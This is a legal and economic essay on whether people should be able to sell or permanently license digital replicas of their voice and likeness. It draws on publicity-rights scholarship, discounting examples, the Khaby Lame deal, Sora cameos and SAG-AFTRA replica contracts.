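Haemmerli (1999), in *Whose Who?*, reaches a similar position from Immanuel Kant's philosophy. She bases the right of publicity on autonomy, rather than on the labour that went into becoming famous, as lawyers usually do. The right therefore belongs to everyone and covers moral as well as financial objections. She imagines a car company that finds out Eddie Murphy drives one of its models and advertises the fact. She disagrees with a professor who assumes that Murphy would only want to be paid. She argues that he might dislike the advertisement or simply not want to appear, and that the choice should be his because he is a human being. He doesn't lose this claim by having sold his image before.

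Autonomy is a better foundation than labour for protecting schoolteachers and other people who have never tried to become famous. It doesn't settle whether they can sell the right, since autonomy includes the power to agree to a sale. Kant would have resisted a complete sale, because he held that a person is his own master but not his own property. Jacoby and Zimmerman observe that Haemmerli's reasoning at least makes it difficult to treat someone's persona as an asset that can be traded like shares.

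Radin thought that in an unequal society a limited and regulated trade, which she called incomplete commodification, may be better than a ban. Her later essay *From Babyselling to Boilerplate* also discusses the objection to "desperate exchanges", which people make because they have no decent alternative. In 2012, Rothman set aside arguments about economic inequality because those with the most valuable publicity rights are the least likely to need the money. Voice cloning has weakened that assumption, because an unknown narrator's voice now has a market value and she may well need the money.

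### What adults may promise

The best reply to all these arguments is that the law respects the binding and even irreversible choices of free adults. People join the army, publish confessional memoirs, get sterilised and appear in pornographic films that will circulate long after they regret them. An author can sell the copyright in her most personal novel and, as Jacoby and Zimmerman point out, the American buyer can turn it into a musical comedy. The philosopher Robert Nozick took this reasoning to its limit in 1974 by accepting that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery.

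The reply is strong for contracts that fall short of slavery. If the law lets a woman of forty choose sterilisation, there should be a good reason to stop her from signing a contract for her voice. People also risk their reputations whenever they work in public, and an actor who takes a terrible part can't withdraw the film.

But offer (a) is permanent and gives someone else continuing authority over the person, while most of these choices lack one of those features. A soldier's term ends, and an employee can resign. A memoir may embarrass its author forever, but the publisher cannot keep adding new confessions to it. A lifelong confidentiality agreement comes closest to offer (a), since it silences someone permanently, but it covers only a particular subject. This explains why a permanent licence for one finished film seems acceptable when a permanent licence for anything at all does not.

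### Is a working replica still a "passive" use?

Jacoby and Zimmerman answer the comparison with slavery more precisely by defining the right of publicity as "purely passive". If creditors took Michael Jordan's right and sold it, the buyer could put Jordan's face on an energy drink but could not make him travel around the country to promote it. American law forbids involuntary servitude, and courts will not order someone to perform a personal service, even if they willingly signed a contract to do so. Since the buyer gets no power over Jordan's labour, Jacoby and Zimmerman see no reason to treat the right differently from other property.

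They admit that the sale would limit Jordan, who could not make competing advertisements without infringing a right he no longer owned. But the law already accepts such restrictions. In 1852 an English court refused to order the opera singer Johanna Wagner to perform, but forbade her to sing for a rival theatre during her three-month engagement. Designers who lose the trademark in their own name face a similar restriction. After Paolo Gucci went bankrupt, a court held that even his later designs belonged to the company that had bought his trademark.

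Rothman answers that "forced nonlabor" can also deprive people of their livelihood. An actor who doesn't own her publicity right can't give a studio the permission it needs to film and promote her. The studio would also have to negotiate with the owner, so it may hire someone else instead.

Jacoby and Zimmerman argue that if states treat the right as property that people can freely sell, creditors should be able to take it, because celebrities should not enjoy the benefits of property without its burdens. Rothman agrees that it looks unfair to let celebrities sell the right while shielding it from creditors, but she would remove the power to sell as well, which also deals with the result in *Goldman v. Simpson*. Jacoby and Zimmerman's argument therefore supports treating sale and seizure alike, but it doesn't show that either is desirable.

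Digital replicas make the passive definition harder to defend. In 2002 Jacoby and Zimmerman included "computer-generated or manipulated images" among passive uses, which was reasonable when most such images were altered old pictures, but a voice clone can now narrate a new book. Rothman anticipated part of this problem in 2012, when she wrote that audiences may be unable to tell an animated likeness from forced labour. She imagined an advertisement in which an animated likeness of Ellen DeGeneres, a vegan, eats a hamburger.

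The clone's work is still not forced labour by Ruth. Forced labour takes a person's time and effort and subjects her body to someone else's orders. The clone takes none of her time, and she may not even know it is working. Losing jobs to the clone does not by itself make her unfree either, since a synthetic voice modelled on no particular person could take the same jobs.

A working clone, however, undermines two of the reassurances in Jacoby and Zimmerman's account. They expected buyer and celebrity to cooperate, because the buyer would have to negotiate with her for new performances or specially posed photographs. With a good likeness model, the buyer can generate most of these itself, so Ruth loses the bargaining power that was supposed to protect her. They also wanted to keep performances out of the right, because otherwise someone who sold it might find she had also sold the benefit of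 her future performances. For a narrator, selling a right that covers new speech in her voice comes very close to that. She keeps her labour, but the company controls an almost perfect substitute and can stop her from selling her own narration.

So the passive/active distinction still explains why selling a replica right is not slavery, but it no longer shows that the seller keeps control of her working life.

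### Why a limited waiver survives

Rothman argues that people can consent to a replica even if nobody else can own their identity rights, because they can waive even a fundamental right for a limited purpose without transferring it. A government worker who accepts limits on her speech doesn't give her employer ownership of her freedom of speech, and she regains all of it when she leaves. Likewise, if Ruth lets a game studio clone her voice for one game, she uses her power to decide and keeps it for everything else.

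If an actor waives her rights over her replica instead of selling them, the studio can't stop her from speaking or from licensing someone else. But a waiver can be so broad that it leaves her nothing to decide. Rothman would therefore forbid people to waive the whole right and would limit each permission to a particular use, typically for one to three years. Rothman makes an exception for finished works. An actor who agrees to appear in a film can't object to its distribution thirty years later, but she can object if the studio digitally recreates her for a sequel without asking.

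Under these rules, offer (c), the single-game licence, would be valid. Offer (b), the ten-year exclusive licence, would probably fail because of its length. Rothman is less certain about shorter exclusive licences, since exclusivity limits what Ruth herself can do. Rothman would allow them if they were narrow and if the company could claim only money for a breach. If Ruth broke a two-year exclusive licence by recording an advertisement for a competitor, she would have to compensate the company, but it could not get a court order to stop her. This limit departs from the Wagner case, and Rothman borrows it from Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar who argued that courts should never force anyone to perform a personal service.

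## Would a ban on sale leave people better or worse off?

A ban on permanent sale leaves people with less money if they need cash immediately or their fame is about to fade. It helps people who become better known after they sign, and people who would have received little or nothing from the buyer. Nobody has measured these effects for replicas. No state replica law limits how long a licence can last, and the federal bill that would cap licences at ten years has not passed.

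### The presumption in favour of sale

Economists usually favour free transfer because it lets things go to whoever can get the most value from them. Suppose Ruth Calder could earn $500 a year from a clone of her own voice, while an audio company with thousands of customers could earn $1,000 a year from it. A sale at a price between those two values would leave both better off, and a ban would lose the extra $500 a year.

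Richard Epstein, a law professor known for defending free markets, started from this presumption in *Why Restrain Alienation?* (1985). He accepted limits on sale mainly where the sale harms people outside it. A gun dealer and his customer may both be happy with a sale, but a person the customer later shoots never agreed to it. Similarly, a farmer with a right to water from a shared river takes what his fields need, but a city that buys the right may take far more, leaving less for everyone downstream. The law could instead punish the harm when it happens, so Epstein's case for restricting the sale is strongest where that is hard to do.

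Some free-market writers reject even these exceptions. *Epstein on alienation*, a rejoinder to Epstein, objects to the limits he would accept on guns, liquor, narcotics, voting and certain books. Epstein would suppress a book explaining how to build an atomic bomb. The rejoinder replies that Marxist books are far more harmful, yet Epstein would not ban them. The analogy is poor, because bomb instructions lead to harm much more directly than a political theory does, but it shows that Epstein's test depends on contestable judgments about how direct a harm has to be.

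Susan Rose-Ackerman allowed more exceptions in an article of the same year. Her exceptions included sales that harm outsiders, and markets in which people lack the information to trade sensibly. She also accepted limits that keep a benefit with the people it is meant for, as when the American government gave land to settlers on condition that they live on it and farm it. A settler who could resell at once might have been fronting for a speculator. She also thought a market in some powers of citizenship, such as votes, would damage democracy.

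### Do replicas fit the exceptions?

An endorsement that the celebrity never chose misleads consumers, as Rothman argues, and the harm falls on them rather than on the buyer or seller. But a ban on sale is poorly suited to preventing this, because a company with a ten-year licence can still mislead the same people for ten years. A compulsory label on synthetic endorsements would address the problem under both sales and licences.

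Ruth's clone may also take work from narrators who signed no agreement. Economists don't normally treat lost business as a reason to forbid a sale, because publishers and listeners gain from the lower prices. A stronger objection is that each narrator may gain by selling, whatever the others do, yet all of them may end up poorer than if nobody had sold. This is a good argument for a union with minimum rates but a weak one for inalienability, because a licensed clone competes with other narrators just as much as one the company owns.

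Pricing the right is a more serious problem. Ruth has to guess what companies will pay for her voice over several decades and how much she will mind losing control of it. Rothman adds that courts disagree about which uses the right covers, so valuing it is more like predicting the outcome of a lawsuit than valuing land. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a ban, since people sell untested patents and shares in new companies all the time. But an audio company can see what thousands of clones have earned, while Ruth has only one offer to go on. This is the kind of ignorance Rose-Ackerman had in mind. Requiring companies to disclose those earnings would help, but Ruth still wouldn't know what the technology will be able to do in 2050.

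Rothman also uses the Tiger Woods example to argue that someone who has sold her identity right has less reason to protect its value. Woods earned an estimated $40 million to $60 million a year from endorsements before his scandals. If an outsider had owned the right to his identity, he would not have borne the full cost of those scandals.

But the details of the example weaken it. Woods had assigned his right to ETW Corp., a company he mostly controlled, so he already had a strong financial reason to avoid a scandal. A ban on sale would not remove the problem either. Rothman cites a draft study by the economists Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango, who estimated that the scandal cost companies $5 billion to $12 billion in shareholder wealth, even though sponsors like these had only paid to use his image. Both buyers and licensees can demand a promise of good behaviour. Rothman objects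 that a promise to a buyer would bind the seller for life, which is a sound reason to prefer licences, but it is an argument about freedom. The issue hardly arises for an audiobook narrator, since most listeners know nothing about her private life.

A sale can also lower the right's value by dividing control. The new owner and the person whose likeness was sold may promote conflicting images, and that person can still sue over false endorsements or defamation. Defenders of sale could reply that a professional owner may manage an image better than a busy actor does. Rothman answers that the actor can hire a manager without selling the right.

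### What a ten-year cap does to the price

Suppose a replica of Ruth earns $1,000 a year for ever, with the first payment a year from now. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because Ruth could invest what she has now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 due in a year is worth about $952 today. The value of the endless series is the yearly income divided by the rate:

$1,000 ÷ 0.05 = $20,000

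The first ten payments are worth

$20,000 × (1 − 1/1.05^10) = $7,722

If buyers compete and pay full value, a ten-year cap therefore cuts the up-front price by $12,278, or about 61%. Ruth still owns the income from the eleventh year onwards, which is worth the same $12,278 today. When the licence ends, she will again hold a right worth $20,000.

So the cap makes no difference to her wealth as long as the income is steady and she can wait for it. The table shows what happens when one of those assumptions fails. In each case the buyer expects a steady $1,000 a year and sets the price accordingly.

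| What happens to Ruth | Permanent sale | Ten-year licence | Later income, valued today | Licence plus later income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income stays at $1,000 | $20,000 | $7,722 | $12,278 | $20,000 |
| She needs cash, and discounts at 20% | $20,000 | $7,722 | $808 | $8,530 |
| She becomes famous, and earns $10,000 a year from year 11 | $20,000 | $7,722 | $122,783 | $130,505 |
| She fades, and earns nothing after year 10 | $20,000 | $7,722 | $0 | $7,722 |

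The cap is hardest on a seller in debt. If Ruth is paying 20% interest on a credit card, income that starts in eleven years is worth very little to her, and the cap costs her more than half of what she could have had. She might try to borrow against the later income at a lower rate, but a lender would want security, and a law that protects the right from creditors also stops her from offering it. Whether this matters depends on the size of the debt, since a ten-year licence would cover a $6,000 dental bill but not $15,000 of arrears.

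The argument for the cap from the case of fame relies on hindsight. Suppose everyone knows that one narrator in a hundred will become famous, but buyers can't tell which. A buyer will then offer each narrator about $21,105 instead of $20,000. Ninety-nine narrators get an extra $1,105 for a success that never comes, and the hundredth gives up more than $100,000. A permanent sale works like insurance, and a cautious person might reasonably want it because, if she never becomes famous, she keeps money that a licence would not have brought her.

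Fennell argues that limits on transfer also affect whether people acquire something in the first place. A company that buys the rights of many unknown athletes expects to profit from the few who become stars, and a cap would take away most of that profit. Fewer companies would then make such offers, so the future stars would be better off, but the other athletes would lose a small payment.

The 61% figure depends heavily on the discount rate. With steady income, a ten-year cap removes 1/(1 + r)^10 of the price, where r is the rate. That is 39% at a rate of 10%, and only 16% at 20%. A buyer who doubts that anyone will want today's clones in 2040 will use a high rate, and will pay little for the later years even without a cap. A cap may therefore cost sellers of a new and risky product much less than the basic example suggests. But if a company stockpiles audiobooks in the tenth year, as the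 federal bill may allow, Ruth's later income will be smaller than the table assumes.

Porat and Sugarman, in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, propose a compromise. The owner may transfer her right, but she can later revoke the transfer without penalty, and no contract can take that power away. Few companies would pay Ruth $20,000 up front for a right she could take back the following week. They would more likely pay her monthly. That would suit a narrator who fears regretting the deal, but one who needs a lump sum would do better with a licence that binds her for a fixed term.

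### Unequal bargaining power

The calculations so far assume that the buyer pays what the right is worth. In 2012, Rothman set aside the possibility of underpayment, reasoning that people with valuable publicity rights rarely need the money.

Her own example of the college athletes counts against her argument, because it shows that people can lack bargaining power for reasons other than poverty. The athletes' rights together brought the NCAA hundreds of millions of dollars in licence fees, yet the athletes had no leverage because anyone who refused to sign could not play.

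Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026), puts much more weight on unequal power. He argues that courts should refuse to enforce perpetual licences for AI-generated performances unless a legislature tells them otherwise. Contestants on *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights for ever, even for media not yet invented. He asks what would happen if the holders of such releases used them to make deepfakes of the contestants, or passed them to someone else who did.

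The standard economic objection is that a company will pay less if it can't get a permanent right. That is true for Ruth, whose price falls from $20,000 to $7,722. The objection is much weaker for a talent show that pays nothing extra for the release, because there is no fee to cut. The show could make other terms of the contract worse or admit fewer contestants, but it needs contestants, and a perpetual right to clone the losing ones can't be worth much to it. A limit would therefore benefit these contestants and leave them with almost nothing to lose.

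Mundy-Jackson would also restrict deals between evenly matched parties, where unequal bargaining power can't be the reason. He acknowledges that lifetime deals can pay both sides well. LeBron James's agreement with Nike is reportedly worth $1 billion, nearly twice the roughly $528 million he has earned as a player. It is an endorsement deal, not a licence to generate new performances, but it shows that a well-advised star may have good reasons to sign for life. If weak bargaining power is the problem, the rule should cover the contestant but not James. California's test, which depends on whether the person had a lawyer or a union, is a rough attempt to make that distinction.

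A cap does not help every weak seller either. Suppose only one company wants Ruth's voice, and it pays her a quarter of the full value. She would get $5,000 for a permanent sale or $1,930 for a ten-year licence. If her bargaining position is no better when the licence ends, her later income is worth another $3,070 today, so her total is still $5,000. If several companies are competing for her voice by then and she gets full value, her total is $14,209. The cap therefore helps most when a seller's bargaining position improves, as it does for young actors at the start of a good career. It does not help a narrator who will always face a single buyer and who needs a minimum rate instead.

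### The Khaby Lame deal

Khaby Lame's $975 million deal with Rich Sparkle Holdings seemed at first to show how much a replica could be worth. In January 2026 the TikTok star and several other shareholders agreed to sell Rich Sparkle the company that manages his brand, Step Distinctive Limited. The other sellers included a Chinese technology company, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Khaby Lame sells creator venture to Rich Sparkle in US$975m deal*. Fortune (2026) reported that the buyer would get access to his livestream sales, endorsements and advertising work. It could also use his image, voice and behaviour to develop an AI twin that would produce new content in many languages. Rich Sparkle forecast sales of $4 billion a year.

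Even the 36-month licence for the twin was unusual, as Mondaq explains. Most endorsement contracts cover particular materials that the celebrity approves, but this twin could sell products live around the clock and perhaps respond to viewers. Such a contract has to limit what the twin may do and settle what happens to the trained model when the licence ends, because the model will still work.

The sellers in Lame's $975 million deal were to receive 75 million Rich Sparkle shares, valued at $13 each, instead of cash. Inc. Arabia notes that Lame's payout depended on the share price. The prices and market values in TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* suggest that Rich Sparkle had only about 12 to 15 million shares at the time, so the sellers would have ended up with more than four-fifths of the company buying their business. The $975 million was mostly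 a claim about what that business would be worth as part of a listed company.

Rich Sparkle Holdings' press release of 11 January, *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company* (2026), announced that the acquisition was complete, but the company's regulatory filings did not support this. A January filing made the deal void if certain conditions were not met by 28 February, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok star Khaby Lame’s $975M merger deal with Rich Sparkle Holdings* (2026), and a filing of 31 March still described it as conditional. The shares reached $150 after the announcement but had fallen to $8.52 by April, which valued the company at $124 million. By then, several large brokerages had blocked or restricted trading in them.

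TheWrap found no filing showing that Lame's side ever received its shares, and he had removed Rich Sparkle's stock symbol from his social media profiles. One investor told TheWrap he thought the whole thing was a scam. An advertising executive compared it to a pump-and-dump, in which insiders talk up a share price and then sell, but she doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Neither he nor the company responded to TheWrap's questions. In July Lame became global brand ambassador for the travel company Holafly, according to *Der weltweit meistgefolgte TikTok-Creator Khaby Lame wird globaler Markenbotschafter bei Holafly* (2026). It remains unclear whether the parties closed the Rich Sparkle deal or formally abandoned it.

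The $975 million is therefore not evidence of what a replica is worth. But the episode weakens one argument for permanent sale, that the seller can exchange an uncertain future for certain money today. Lame was offered shares in a small company that had no record of working with creators. If he had permanently assigned his identity right for those shares and the deal had closed, he could have been left with nearly worthless stock while a failing company, or whoever bought its assets, owned the right to his face. With a 36-month licence, he could have lost at most three years of control.

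### What is known about replica pay

We have too little pay data to say how far real prices would fall under a cap. The known figures come from single deals and lawsuits, such as the fees that Lovo's anonymous buyers paid Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage for ordinary recordings, and each reflects the terms of one deal. TheWrap reports that the industry doesn't know what celebrity avatars should be worth, whereas buyers of music rights have a fair idea what a star's catalogue is worth.

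Union contracts provide a different benchmark. Under the agreement that ended the 2023 American actors' strike, a studio that uses a replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have played in person must pay her for the days she would have worked. That rule ties payment for the replica to the actor's ordinary wage, and doesn't show how a buyer would price fifty years of use compared with ten.

The nearest real test comes from non-compete clauses, which also restrict what people can do with their own skills after they sign. Oregon banned them for most hourly workers in 2008. If employers had been paying these workers extra to sign, the ban should have lowered their wages. Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr found in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2022) that the ban raised wages by 2% to 3% on average. This supports limits for people like the talent-show contestants,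 who get little or nothing for the rights they give up. It is a poor guide to Ruth's lump sum, because hourly workers rarely negotiate a separate price for a non-compete clause.

If Congress passes the NO FAKES bill, economists could compare what companies paid for replica licences before and after it took effect. Union contracts that cover replicas would be exempt from the bill's ten-year cap on licences, so they could serve as a comparison group. But economists would need to see the fees, which most replica contracts keep confidential.

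## Is consent to a replica informed, and can it be withdrawn?

People who agree to a digital replica usually know that a company will copy their face or voice, but they often know much less about what the copy will say or whether the company will also use their recordings to improve its other products. Consumer services often promise that users can leave, but ask them to approve very broad uses. Contracts for film and game actors describe the uses more precisely, but make it harder for an individual actor to back out.

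### Four separate permissions

Ruth Calder could give an audio company any of these permissions without giving the others:

- Recording: the company may record her reading a script.
- Training: the company may feed the recordings to software. This could mean building a likeness model of Ruth, or improving a general speech model that serves all of its customers.
- A class of uses: the company may use her clone for a type of work, such as audiobooks.
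- One finished output: the company may publish a particular audiobook that she has heard and approved.

Yin, the voice actor in the Beijing case, had agreed only to the recording. In other contracts, one signature grants several permissions. Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity* describes an agreement between Khaby Lame and Rich Sparkle that granted rights to develop and deploy Lame's digital twin. Developing the twin means training a model, and deploying it covers many possible uses. Combining these permissions makes commercial sense because few companies would pay to build a model they might not be allowed to use. But that doesn't justify including permission to improve a general model, which the company could do without Ruth's voice.

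### What consumer services promise

*Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) examines services that let ordinary people make replicas of themselves. Some copy a voice (ElevenLabs asks for ten to thirty seconds of audio), some build a talking video presenter from photographs or footage, and some learn to imitate a person's writing from her emails and messages. Binker Cosen, a lawyer, made a replica of herself to take a phone call during a conference talk. It took her a matter of days, with little technical knowledge or money.

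Her study is a legal essay based on product pages, terms of service and earlier research. She did not draw a sample of services or count their terms, so she can explain how controls can fail but not how often they do.

| Control | What it offers the user | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live consent check | Proof that the person in the recording is the one agreeing | It comes at sign-up, before she has seen any use |
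| Choice about training | A say in whether her recordings improve other models | She may have to accept this or give up the replica |
| Deletion | Removal of the replica linked to her account | Her recordings may still influence other models, and she can't check |
| Content filters | A block on some scripts and uses | They miss some forbidden uses and stop some legitimate ones |
| Export | Copies of her finished audio and video | The replica itself usually can't move to another service |

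Synthesia, which makes video presenters, has one of the stricter consent checks. The user must record her consent live, and she must be the person in the footage Synthesia uses to build the avatar. But according to Binker Cosen, Synthesia's customer terms let the company decide whether to keep or update a custom avatar after the contract ends, so a customer who depends on her avatar for work could lose it. Synthesia promises to delete the avatar when the customer deletes her account, subject to legal limits. Her subscription partly determines which topics the avatar may discuss, such as news or legal advice.

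The all-or-nothing choice about training is the most serious of these failures. A person who has lost her voice to illness may use a clone of it every day. If she later objects to the company training other models on her recordings, she may have to give up the clone to stop it. Binker Cosen writes that users face this choice "in many cases", but the works she cites on training concern generative AI in general, not replica services. Her account is plausible, but someone still needs to compare the services' actual terms. Either way, a simple remedy is for services to ask about wider training separately and let users change their answer without losing their replicas.

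### Sora's cameos

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched on 30 September 2025, gave people unusually strong power to withdraw consent. The app made short clips from typed prompts. A user who wanted to appear in them first had to follow a series of instructions to prove her identity, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). She could then let friends put her likeness, or "cameo", in their videos, and the app notified her when they did. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that she could "revoke access at any time". She could also see and delete any video that included her, even another user's draft.

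This amounted to a veto over each output, but only after somebody had made it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose the setting that let anyone use her cameo. She soon found a video in which she appeared pregnant, made by a stranger whose profile consisted entirely of similar fetish videos. Willison, in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, quoted her account and doubted that any automatic filter could recognise so many different fetishes. Notopoulos had agreed to a class of uses that included this video, but it would be absurd to say she had agreed to the video itself.

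The influencer and boxer Jake Paul also opened his cameo to the public. Users made clips of him giving makeup tutorials and robbing a 7-Eleven. He then threatened to sue in a video he made while clumsily putting on makeup, and the next day he announced that he was an OpenAI investor, as Scientific American reported. His complaint was a joke and probably an advertisement, so it isn't evidence that he regretted consenting.

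OpenAI responded to criticism by letting users block political content or particular words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*. These settings let people narrow the range of uses they permitted, but helped only with uses they had thought of in advance, and few people would think to forbid videos that show them pregnant.

On 23 March 2026 OpenAI relaxed the rule that people had to enrol themselves. Users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that those people had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to videos made from these photographs and watermarked them when users shared them. But it relied on the uploader's word for consent, and the person in the photograph might not have a Sora account to find and delete the video.

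OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora. It wanted to narrow its focus, and the app used a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) set 24 September as the end of developers' access and promised to delete users' data permanently after any final export period. The shutdown stopped new videos more completely than any user's revocation could, but it could not recall clips that people had already copied elsewhere.

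### What the actors' union has negotiated

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen and voice actors, has dealt with the problem mainly by controlling when a studio may ask for consent. Its film and television rules date from the agreement that ended the 2023 strike, and a new agreement amends them from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved the new agreement on 4 June (SAGindie, *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*, 2026), with 91.4% in favour (Screen Daily, 2026).

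SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) sets out the basic procedure for a replica made on the job:

1. The studio notifies the actor at least 48 hours before it scans her, or when it hires her if that is later. She must separately sign or initial her consent, and the studio generally treats the scan as paid work.
2. To use the replica for new scenes in the same film, the studio needs her consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". It needs no consent if the scene stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded.
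3. To use the replica in another film or medium, the studio has to obtain a new consent and negotiate pay for it. It may not ask for this when it hires her.

The timing rule in the last step protects the actor when she has the least bargaining power, because once the studio has hired her, she can refuse the later use without losing the job. As an exception, the studio may ask for consent at the start for named projects such as a trilogy, provided it describes the use in each film. Even then, the consent counts only if the studio also employs her in the later film, or if she has died by the time production starts. A studio therefore can't hire a living actor for one film and use only her replica in the two sequels.

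The studio still owns the replica. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares this to film clips, which a studio owns but cannot reuse without the actor's consent and further pay. Under the 2026 agreement, a studio that sells the replica remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the buyer promises in writing to follow the same rules and the union accepts that the buyer can meet its financial obligations. The NO FAKES bill has no similar rule for a licence that passes to a new company.

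The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several changes that close gaps in the 2023 text. Studios can now build a replica from the film's own footage without scanning anybody, and the agreement treats the result as a replica made on the job. "Scripted" now refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene, so a studio can't write a new line afterwards and claim it needed no consent. For films that begin shooting from July 2027, a studio will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language.

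The union's video-game contract takes the same approach but has different pay rules. Members approved it in July 2025, after a strike of almost a year, and it runs until October 2028.

| | Film and television | Video games |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a replica made on the job | The days the actor would have worked, unless her existing pay covers them | One session fee for every 300 lines of generated speech |
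| Pay for a replica made from other material | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them | Whatever the parties agree, with a minimum only for speech generated during play |
| Consent to later projects at hiring | Only for named projects in a series | Only for a planned franchise |
| Use during a strike | Forbidden where it needs consent and the actor could refuse to work | Consent suspended, except for live speech already built into a game |

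A replica made from other material might come from an actor's podcast interviews, or from typing her name into a generative AI system. In both industries the studio generally needs her consent, with exceptions for satire, biography and other uses that the US Constitution protects. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes a further exception for games, where a studio needs no new consent if it gets the replica from a licensing company the actor has authorised. An actor who signs up with such a company should check what it may approve on her behalf.

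The film agreement used to leave pay for these replicas entirely to negotiation. Without the new minimum, a studio could save money by licensing an actor's existing replica instead of hiring her.

The video-game contract requires a fuller description of the intended use than most replica licences do. According to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech* (2025), the studio must disclose the game's genre, the size of the role, whether the actor would be reprising a character, and whether the material is sexual or violent or includes slurs. It must also say whether the replica will generate speech during play. If the use stops matching the description, the consent is no longer valid.

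A line is about ten words, so a studio that generates 60,000 words of dialogue would owe 20 session fees. Within 90 days of the game's release, the studio must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The report depends on the studio's honesty, but the union can compare it with the finished game. Users of the consumer services have no comparable way to check what a company has done.

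These contracts leave actors uninformed in other ways. A film studio now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but it doesn't automatically have to tell the actor the reason. The rules on training are weaker still. If a studio sells an outside company the right to train a public generative AI system on its films, the 2026 agreement requires it to notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal, but the actor gets no veto under that clause.

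Enforcement is limited too. Under the 2023 text, an actor whose studio breaks the replica rules can win only money in arbitration, not an order to remove the scene. The video-game rules cover only replicas that are "objectively identifiable" as the actor, a test that the contract does not clearly define, according to Davis+Gilbert. A studio that trained on an actor's voice and then altered the result until she was no longer identifiable would apparently owe her nothing.

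### Why replicas matter in a strike

A strike works because the employer can't get the work done. If an actor's earlier consent lets a studio use her replica while she is on strike, the studio can hold out longer.

SAG-AFTRA explained in its 2024 bulletin that the 2023 film agreement let studios keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented to that specific use. The union maintained that this would not weaken a strike, but two years later it bargained for a ban on such use. The ban withdraws consent collectively, because it overrides permissions that individual actors have already given. The studio's loss is also easier to justify than in an ordinary withdrawal, since a strike would have stopped the live actors' work as well.

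During a strike, video game actors can suspend consent to the generation of new material, TRT World reported. But they can't use a strike to revoke consent for a replica that a studio has already built into a game to produce speech during play. If they could, characters in games that people had already bought might fall silent. The exception is understandable, but it covers the speech that actors know least about.

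### Do people understand what they agree to?

In a survey by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy, 85% of creators were open to creating a digital twin of themselves, according to Agility PR Solutions' *New Billion Dollar Boy research reveals creators both curious and concerned* (2025). The agency also surveyed 4,000 consumers, and 57% thought such twins erode trust in creators' content. The 85% figure measures interest in the idea, not how many creators understood the terms of a real licence or regretted signing one.

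An experiment with website terms gives reason to doubt that consent to a replica is always informed. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. About 98% missed clauses that let the network share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment. An actor whose livelihood depended on the terms would surely read more carefully than students with little at stake. But the experiment is a reasonable guide to how someone signing up for a voice-cloning app would treat its terms.

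Researchers could measure how well people understand replica licences by asking those who have just signed one whether it permits particular uses, then comparing their answers with the contract. A year later, they could measure regret by playing the same people a sample of what their replica has produced and asking whether they would sign again.

### Three rules for withdrawal

A replica licence that Ruth cannot end binds her more tightly than a contract for the same work in person. If she walks out of a recording session, the work stops, and although she may owe the studio money, American courts will not order her to go back and perform. The studio can keep using a replica after she changes her mind, unless the contract or the law makes it stop.

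Suppose a studio pays Ruth $50,000 to use a clone of her voice for the lead in an animated film. Halfway through production she wants to withdraw. Recording another actor and adjusting the animation would cost the studio $200,000.

If Ruth can stop future use at will, she leaves and the studio bears the $200,000. This respects her change of mind, but it also lets her threaten to leave when she has no real objection. The studio would rationally pay her almost $200,000 to stay, nearly four times her original fee. A studio that foresaw this would offer her less at the start. If it expected one actor in twenty to withdraw at this stage, the average cost would be $10,000 per contract, a fifth of Ruth's fee. The studio might also avoid the problem by using a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody.

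If Ruth can stop future use of her replica by paying damages, as Spanish law broadly allows, she can leave but will owe the studio $200,000. The threat to leave no longer works, because carrying it out would cost her as much as it cost the studio. But only a rich actor could afford to use this right. A cap on damages would help. If Ruth only had to return her $50,000 fee, she could leave over something she cared about deeply, while an actor who was bluffing would still have a good reason to stay. The studio would still lose $150,000, which it could insure against or allow for when setting the fee.

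If the licence has a fixed term and no exit, the studio can finish the film whatever Ruth thinks of it. This gives the studio the most certainty, so it should bring her the highest fee. The bargain is reasonable if she has read the script and knows roughly what her clone will say, but it is much harder to defend for a ten-year licence covering any advertisement the company may later think of.

### The half-finished film

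The studio's strongest argument is that it spent money because Ruth gave it permission. Dozens of other people may have worked on the film, and they did nothing to make her change her mind. A right to withdraw at will would let one person undo all their work.

That argument fails if the studio caused the problem. If it told Ruth that the film was a children's comedy and then turned it into a violent thriller, she never agreed to the thriller, so she isn't changing her mind by objecting. She should be able to stop it without paying anything, and a rule that limits her to money damages is too weak.

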